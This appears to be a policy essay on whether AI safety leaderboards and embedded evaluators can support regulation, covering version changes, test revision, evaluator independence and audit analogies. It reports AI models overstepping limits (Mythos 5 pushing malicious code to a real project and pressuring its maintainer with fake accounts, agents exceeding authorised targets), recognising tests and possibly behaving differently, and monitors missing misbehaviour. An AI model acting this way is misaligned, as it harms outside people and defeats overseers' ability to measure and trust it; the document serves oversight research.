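*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* came out on 29 July 2026 with results for four models. By early December, newer models from all four developers were in use. The table uses Gray Swan's results for Grok and a Chinese news report, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), for the other three.

| Model ranked in July | Newer model by early December |
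|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.7 |

Sol, OpenAI's cheaper line for everyday work, changed more often than the table shows. GPT-5.6 Sol became publicly available on 9 July, according to Forkast, a news site. GPT-6 Sol followed in September. On 7 October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reported test results for an update that kept the same name. GPT-6.2 Sol arrived on 17 November. OpenAI offered four versions of Sol in 19 weeks, and FAR.AI's July result applied only to the first.

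FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear. Until it adds a model's successor, a regulator can't assume that the successor is at least as safe as the earlier model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews developers' safety reports, relays OpenAI's statement that the GPT-6.2 models had lost some of their resistance to jailbreaks during development. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

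### When the test changes too

Operators revise their tests on their own schedule. They have little choice but to revise them, because questions leak, attackers invent new methods, and models eventually reach the top of the scale. FAR.AI calls its minimal standard version 1.0 and intends to raise it, so a model that meets the standard now could later fail it without having changed.

Two scores are hard to compare when both the model and the test may have changed. On the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, run by the security company F5, GPT-5.5's score rose from 65.35 to 78.47 between editions in mid-2026. Readers can't tell from the two scores alone whether the model improved or the test became easier. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier safety reports are generally not comparable with those in its latest ones, because its questions, graders and policies change. It also says that its current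 figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

Revision can also favour newer models. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by attacking its earlier models, and says those models' lower scores are therefore expected. A newer model could look safer only because it is vulnerable to different attacks. As a partial precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program that supplied no training data for the new model.

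One way to make scores comparable again after a test changes is to run the old and new versions on the same model. Suppose model A scores 90 on the spring edition and 78 on the autumn edition, so the autumn edition is 12 points harder for A. If model B scores 84 on the autumn edition, it is 6 points ahead of A, even though its score is lower than A's spring score. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to its report. This method requires the old model to be available and unchanged. Open-weight models are useful because the operator can keep a copy for years.

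Another method is to keep some questions, called anchor items, in every edition. Suppose the two editions share 200 questions, and A got 90% of them right in spring while B got 93% right in autumn. This is only weak evidence that B is better, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. With 1,000 shared questions, it would fall to about 1.2 points. Anchor items are also the most likely to have leaked, because they are the oldest questions in the test. An operator who can afford it should use both methods, and suspect a leak if new models gain much more on the anchor items than on fresh questions.

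A law that relied on such a test would have to state which edition applied and how long a pass remained valid.

### Whether models can recognise a test

Even if nobody alters the product or the test, the score can mislead if the model recognises that it is being evaluated. Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model records of conversations and asking which came from tests. Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 such records and found that leading models did much better than chance. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model in that study still did worse than a simple human baseline.

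*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from AISI, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model in each company's family scored highest.

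Such figures depend on the method. Questions that work well with one model can work badly with another, so Li and colleagues chose the best set for each. They also found that which model had written a real-use record affected how test-like the record seemed to every judge, accounting for about 11% of the variation in ratings. The study measures how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, not how often they do so unprompted or whether they then act differently.

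It is less certain whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work finding that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. It also cites a study that deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests, which at least shows that this is possible. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised tests more often, and the two organisations found evidence that this explained part of the drop.

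Testers can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol could have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, showed higher rates of test awareness. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported Apollo's conclusion that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. According to the OpenAI report that Mowshowitz reviews, GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

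### AISI's replay of an incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with a connection to the real internet. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unauthorised actions and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for generally released models were off.

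AISI then replayed the episode without internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI stopped the record just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real and unrelated person. The more information AISI added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the exercise, it attacked in every run. Five of the six other models tested also attacked frequently in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that an attack would do harm. This is a reason to distrust questionnaires like the one the Systemic Risk Index uses for loss of control.

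The team also built 100 new scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5. This would look like rapid progress on a leaderboard, but the later Anthropic models also recognised alignment tests far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility of being tested in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

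A model that recognises a test may also score worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of AISI's runs, against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 89% of the runs Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved worse than it would on the real internet, although the attacks still broke its instructions. In a different test, OpenAI found the opposite order, with Sol going beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. A regulator with only one of these tests might have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

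AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. That seems right, since Mythos 5 had also described a real person as simulated. A good score is less trustworthy when the model recognises tests, which is another reason for regulators to rely mainly on bad scores.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and much less on the road.

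In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that diesels could meet it on the road.

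Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for repair. California's air regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. American regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015, more than a year after the independent test results came out, the company admitted what the software did. Independent testers had found the discrepancy, but it took an authority with control over sales to make Volkswagen explain it. This supports using independent tests as an input to regulation.

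The comparison with AI has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, so investigators could find it and prove intent. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no particular piece of code to find. Road testing is also harder to reproduce for AI. A car's exhaust is the same whether or not the trip is an experiment, but a model may recognise a tester's made-up request even when it comes through an ordinary account.

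### Keeping track of versions

If every change to a deployed system produced a new version number, a leaderboard could print the number next to the score, and readers could check whether it matched the product they were using. Developers already offer software companies access to fixed versions of a model. They could do the same for the filters and instructions, although a company that adjusts its filters every day would soon have hundreds of version numbers. The public would still have to trust that the numbers were accurate, but the detection methods described above could be used to spot-check them.

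Notice of changes is easier to use, because testers then know when to test again. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists safety reports and updates, including the October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and another to Luna on 29 October. But OpenAI decides which changes get a report. A law could require companies to give notice of any change that weakens a safeguard, and let them agree routine changes with regulators in advance, as the United States does for some medical devices.

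*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government register of the most advanced models. Developers would have to enter each model before release, with details such as its size, its training data and the results of their own tests, and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Companies would have to check that the models they use are registered. The register would not set safety standards or license models, but an agency would at least know which models exist and whom to hold responsible for them.

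The proposal is too slow to keep up with frequent version changes, and it covers mostly the model. Sol changed three times in 19 weeks, and the October update, which kept the same name, could have fallen between two half-yearly checks. A change to filters or routing would not show up in a model's size or training data. To save paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would also let developers group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable ones. Full information might then be missing for a cheaper model with more users. Requiring developers to update their information as soon as a safeguard changes would fix much of this, but it would add paperwork.

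### Testing the product in use

Unannounced retests through ordinary accounts would catch a company that gives testers a special version. The retests needn't be large. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests in March and 5% after an unannounced change. With 1,000 requests in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so a 3-point rise is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 requests, it is about 2.6 points, so the rise could easily be chance. The threshold for investigating a result also has to be strict. If an agency tested 50 unchanged models every week and investigated every result with less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, it would have two or three false alarms a week.

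Developers may close accounts that send many harmful requests, as they should with real attackers. An agency could require them to reopen testers' accounts, but asking would reveal who the testers are. It would be better to spread the requests over many accounts from the start.

Retests don't solve test recognition, but operators can reduce it by making tests look more like real work. They could use *EvalDetectBench* to find which of their tests models recognise most easily and rewrite those first. In one study cited by *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, researchers altered a model's internal calculations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Leaderboard operators can't do this with closed models unless the developer gives them access.

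Evidence from real use avoids this problem to the extent that nobody is staging a test. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. Before release, it also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work with Codex, its programming agent, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were realistic, but they came from one company's employees, and OpenAI chose what to count. Monitors also miss some misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident there.

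Developers hold nearly all of this evidence, and customers' privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations themselves. An agency with legal powers could demand the rates at which monitors flag each version and compare them with its leaderboard scores. If a model rarely misbehaved on the leaderboard but often set off the monitors when customers used it, the agency would have found the same kind of gap that the West Virginia researchers found on the road.

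## Who pays and controls the evaluators

The fifth premise is that whoever carries out the retests and reads the monitoring data is independent of the companies under test. A third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests AI systems it neither develops nor sells, meets the simplest version of this premise by definition. But a developer can have a good deal of power over an evaluator it doesn't own.

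### Six kinds of dependence

An evaluator's independence has at least six parts:

- money: whether the developer pays for the tests or buys other services from the evaluator;
- access: whether the evaluator needs the developer's permission to do the work;
- choice of tests: who decides which model and which risks to examine;
- publication: who can cut, delay or block the findings;
- staff: whether the testers have worked for the developer, hope to, or have friends there;
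- ideology: whether the testers hold views about AI that make some findings more welcome than others.

An evaluator that can afford to lose a developer's fee may still depend on the developer's products. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the developer with access much like an employee's. Anthropic pays Accenture, which has so many other clients that losing the fee wouldn't ruin it. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A finding that Claude is unsafe would be awkward for a company that has given it to its own programmers. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. It acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no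 settled system for funding such work and there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see.

Ideology is the hardest of the six to regulate. People who choose careers testing AI for catastrophic risks tend to think those risks are serious, and they may look harder for a bioweapons problem than for bad financial advice. An agency can't sensibly ban evaluators from having opinions, but it can ask for results that a sceptic could reproduce. A leaderboard score is easier to reproduce than a judgement based on confidential documents.

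### An evaluator that takes no fee

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, is hard to classify as independent or not, because it depends on Anthropic for almost everything except money.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

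Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and did so.

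Readers therefore know the conclusion and that they can't check it. This is much better than not knowing about the redactions, but it is still much less open than a leaderboard whose methods anyone can read. That openness may be hard to combine with this kind of evaluation, because the evidence that best shows how fast a company is moving is also what its competitors most want to see.

Redactions sometimes matter less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

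There is some evidence that METR doesn't go easy on its hosts, even though it needs their permission to return. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as METR's main report, agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please its host would have left out the second finding. But one public disagreement can't show how many other sentences were softened, and METR hasn't yet had to tell a host that its flagship model should come off the market.

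Access to confidential information can also make evaluators say less about a developer than outsiders would. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy that tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping judgements about them outside official communications. The rule is reasonable, since no company would share secrets with people who hinted at them, but it leaves the people who know most about a developer's weaknesses the least free to discuss them.

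The harshest critic of the arrangement is probably Gyges (2026), who argues in the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges says METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards that accountants have to meet.

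The objection about social ties seems weaker than the one about revocation. Few people understand how to test the most advanced models, and many of them know one another, so a rule that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave no competent evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't revoke its supervisors' access.

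### Anthropic's terms in October

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

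Anthropic announced its terms two days after that story, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The update gives METR employee-like access and says METR will publish its risk assessments. Evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive information. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

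Denying companies a veto matters a lot, because a company that could block a report could hide its worst results. But the power to redact can come close to a veto over the evidence, as the November report showed. Readers who distrust METR, or just want to check its reasoning, see only its conclusion. The law professor Evelyn Aswad has questioned whether Anthropic's approach will create any meaningful oversight (Aswad 2026, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*).

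### OpenAI's terms in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Three of the two developers' arrangements are detailed enough to compare.

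| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and monitoring data; pre-approved employees | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the developer may cut | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
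| What the evaluator may reveal about the cuts | That they occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Two further restrictions could matter more than the redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The public therefore won't hear from Transluce if the most alarming behaviour turns up in an unreleased model. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

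Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, devices and workspace. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is more independent than the researchers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it belongs to the same organisation. It will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, but no public authority is listed as a recipient.

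Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

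The assessors also differ in whom they work for in practice. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. METR has more freedom to choose its tests. OpenAI assigned it the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but METR sets its own priorities within that run.

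### When the developer chooses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who evaluates them, which can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests, and five evaluators' estimates of that rate vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point because they write their tests differently. If the developer can tell from their past work which evaluator is likely to report the lowest figure, and hires that one, the published rate will average about 3.8%. Under a legal limit of 4%, the model would pass more often than not.

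A developer can gain by choosing among evaluators in the same way that it can gain by testing many model variants on Arena. Nobody has to lie, and an investigator who read the chosen evaluator's files would find nothing wrong. In reality, developers can't predict results this well, and both companies have hired evaluators with a record of criticising them. To fix either problem, someone other than the developer has to choose, or the public has to see all the results.

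### What outsiders can and can't see

FAR.AI and Gray Swan test models that are already on sale, so they are far more independent than METR or Transluce in how they get access to models and publish results.

Evaluators who work outside a company see less than those embedded in it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model misses risks that arise while a company is still using it internally, and can't assess the procedures around it, such as whether monitors cover every use. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the example supports the conclusion.

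So, roughly speaking, the testers with the most freedom have the least information. Premise 5 therefore depends on the kind of claim being checked. A public-access leaderboard gives better evidence on whether a released model resists jailbreaks, because its operators can publish everything and others can repeat the test. It provides no useful evidence on whether a company monitors its internal agents properly.

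### Leaderboards with customers

Testing through public access frees an evaluator from needing permission, but it doesn't supply an income. Arena earns money from the companies it ranks.

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. That September it began selling evaluations, carried out by its community of voters, to businesses and AI developers. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that customers were using the service at a rate worth about $30 million a year, and that investors had just valued the company at $1.7 billion. Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor in Arena, had also invested in Mistral and xAI, whose models Arena ranks.

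When it became a company, Arena promised that the leaderboard would never favour or disfavour any provider and would reflect its users' preferences. Its argument is fairly good, because the scores come from visitors' votes and an employee who wanted to help a customer couldn't just type in a higher number. But Arena still decides how often each model appears, when to retire one and how developers may test unreleased versions. Singh and colleagues criticised those decisions before the paid service existed. A paying developer may also learn what Arena's voters like and improve its rank without any favour from the staff. Credit-rating agencies that take fees from bond issuers have a similar conflict of interest.

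No public evidence shows that a payment has changed an Arena score, but an outsider would have trouble finding such evidence because the relevant facts are in contracts and internal records. A regulator that relied on the ranking would want to know what share of Arena's revenue came from each ranked developer.

Gray Swan sells security testing and protective software for AI systems, and AI developers have sponsored some of its competitions. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it used a benchmark that Gray Swan had built and run. A company that sells such protection benefits when the public thinks models are easy to attack, but it also benefits from staying on good terms with the developers who hire it. These incentives conflict, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

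Gray Swan also has a staff tie to OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score on Gray Swan's cheating test. OpenAI also ranks near the top of other safety leaderboards, so this score is not evidence of favouritism. The score is credible because of these independent results, and a regulator with only Gray Swan's tracker would need to repeat part of the test.

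### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These conflicts might distort results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 paper by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, provides the best evidence on how much they do and whether changing the incentives helps. It reports a field experiment on industrial pollution in India.

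The state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants, and assigned about half of them at random to a new system with several changes:

1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
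2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the plant.
3. Technical staff from independent institutions returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, which would not have happened if auditors had reported honestly.

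Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The difference persisted in comparisons of the same firms' reports under both systems, so the firms evidently knew how to measure pollution properly and did so when they had a financial incentive. Plants under the new system then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old one, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its auditors in 2015.

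The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. This matters for AI because developers and evaluators have adopted the changes unevenly. METR and Transluce already take no fee from the developers they assess, but the developers still choose them, and nobody routinely repeats their work. If most of the benefit in Gujarat came from the repeat checks, refusing payment achieves less than it appears to.

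Some of the conditions in Gujarat have no counterpart in AI. Particulates have a legal limit and a standard measuring instrument, so a false reading was clearly false, whereas two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model's answer gives real help with a weapon. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to reassign among them, while AI has only a handful of leading developers. Finally, the regulator could close a plant, which gave owners a reason to care about accurate reports. Without that power, truthful audits might have improved the records without reducing pollution.

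The general finding probably carries over to AI evaluation. Auditors who are able to report accurately may not do so if the company they audit controls their next job, and moderately priced changes to their incentives can correct much of this. It would be surprising if AI evaluators were wholly immune, though many work at nonprofits and took the job because they care about the outcome, which can't be assumed of pollution auditors.

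### Remedies

Rechecking leaderboard results costs less than rechecking smokestack emissions, because software can do most of the work. Suppose an evaluator marks 1,000 answers and wrongly marks 30 harmful ones as safe. A second evaluator who re-marks a random 200 would find about six of them on average, and would have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding none. If the first evaluator had wrongly cleared just three, the second would miss all of them about half the time. Rechecking a fifth of the answers is therefore likely to reveal systematic leniency but can easily miss an occasional favour. A second team could recheck an embedded evaluation only if the developer agreed to give it the same access as the first.

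The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, relies mainly on disclosure. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency, and Transluce will use it to document how it worked at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds four assurance levels, ranging from an audit limited in time and scope to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the developer. Labelling audits by level would stop a company from presenting a six-week pilot as a full audit. However, disclosure doesn't reduce the developer's power, and the forum can't make anyone accept its conditions, so an evaluator that insists on them may lose the work to one that doesn't.

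With pooled fees, developers would pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, so no single developer could punish an unfavorable report by withholding payment. The fund would need managers whom the developers can't dismiss. Otherwise, developers could still act together to cut off funding for an evaluator whose reports embarrassed them all. Pooling also wouldn't solve METR's problem with access.

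Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their evaluators. It works best with a large pool of evaluators, and the pool is now small: METR alone is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the anti-leak measures that Reuters described would shrink the pool further by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An agency could begin by randomly choosing one of several qualified evaluators to repeat part of a test, which requires far fewer people than randomly assigning all the work.

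Public-access testers, by contrast, need protection from the companies they test. Developers' terms of service commonly prohibit attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and a researcher who does this without permission risks losing their account or, in the worst case, being sued. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, ask developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A voluntary promise would help, but the developer could withdraw it, so if a regulator relies on a leaderboard, the law should protect its testers. The law would have to define good faith narrowly enough that criminals can't gain protection by claiming to run a benchmark.

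A regulator with the power to compel information can also see behind the most serious redactions. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep evidence from its rivals, and OpenAI already allows a board committee to read Transluce's full findings. An agency that can keep trade secrets confidential could demand the unredacted reports, including results on internal-only models, and check whether the public versions represent them fairly.

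## Whether publishing a bad score changes what companies do

Even an honest evaluator with full access can't make a developer fix anything. The sixth premise, that a bad score has consequences, matters mainly when a leaderboard replaces regulation, because the publisher then depends on others, most obviously the developer's customers, to punish the developer.

### From a score to a repair

Pressure from customers works only if five things happen:

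1. customers see the score;
2. they understand it;
3. they care enough to act on it;
4. they can switch to a better product;
5. the company responds by fixing the fault.

A bad score affects fewer customers at each step between seeing it and switching to another model. Suppose 30% of a model's customers see the score, half of those understand it, a fifth of those care, and half of those can easily switch. The developer would lose 1.5% of its customers, which it might not notice in a growing market. If every customer saw the score and nothing else changed, the developer would still lose only 5%.

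Better design can help with the first two steps. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index gives higher scores to models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, so part of the score reflects something ordinary customers would notice.

For misuse, the chain usually fails at the third step, because the likely victims aren't the customers. But an agent that cheats, for example by deleting a colleague's file, harms the customer paying for it. Publishing Gray Swan's cheating scores should therefore change companies' behavior more than publishing its misuse scores.

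Attackers care a great deal about misuse scores and can switch models easily. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards cost $24, and that anyone could find the components of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching. Attackers could also find the weakest model by trying several, so the ranking probably saves them only a little time. But if it does lead some of them to switch to a weaker model, it increases the risk of misuse until the developer repairs the safeguards.

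### Face analysis companies after a public audit

Companies sometimes fix their products without losing customers first. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up on Gender Shades, an audit that had tested how well commercial programs classified photographs of 1,270 members of parliament as male or female. Gender Shades named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, in early 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini retested all three on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

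| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on all faces, first test | Error on all faces, retest | Error on darker-skinned women, first test | Error on darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
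| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released updates within seven months of the audit. The two unnamed companies had error rates similar to those the named companies had before it.

The comparison falls short of a controlled experiment because Amazon and Kairos were not tested the first time, so nobody can tell whether they were improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used and could have tuned their programs to suit them. Still, it is unlikely that all three were about to make such large improvements anyway, so the audit probably led to much of the change.

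The people these programs misclassified were mostly not their buyers, so this case counts against the view that publicity works only through customers. But companies had more commercial reason to fix these errors than they have to prevent misuse. Buyers of face analysis want accurate results, and a program that makes fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women is better for almost everyone, whereas a stronger misuse filter can make a model more annoying to use.

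Naming a company doesn't always lead it to fix its system either. When the retest named Amazon in January 2019, the company disputed the method and said the researchers had used an outdated version of its software. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, when many people besides auditors were pressuring it.

### Transparency scores that rose and then fell

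The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few public AI company scorecards with several years of results. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude.) The index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company discloses, such as the energy used in training.

| Edition | Average score | Companies scored | Companies that submitted reports |
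|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | None; researchers gathered public information |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | 14 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | 7 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports improvement in every part of the index within seven months. Much of the improvement came from a change in procedure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the second edition asked companies to report on themselves and let them include facts they had never published. On average, a company disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 items. The public did gain information, though part of the gain was companies clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

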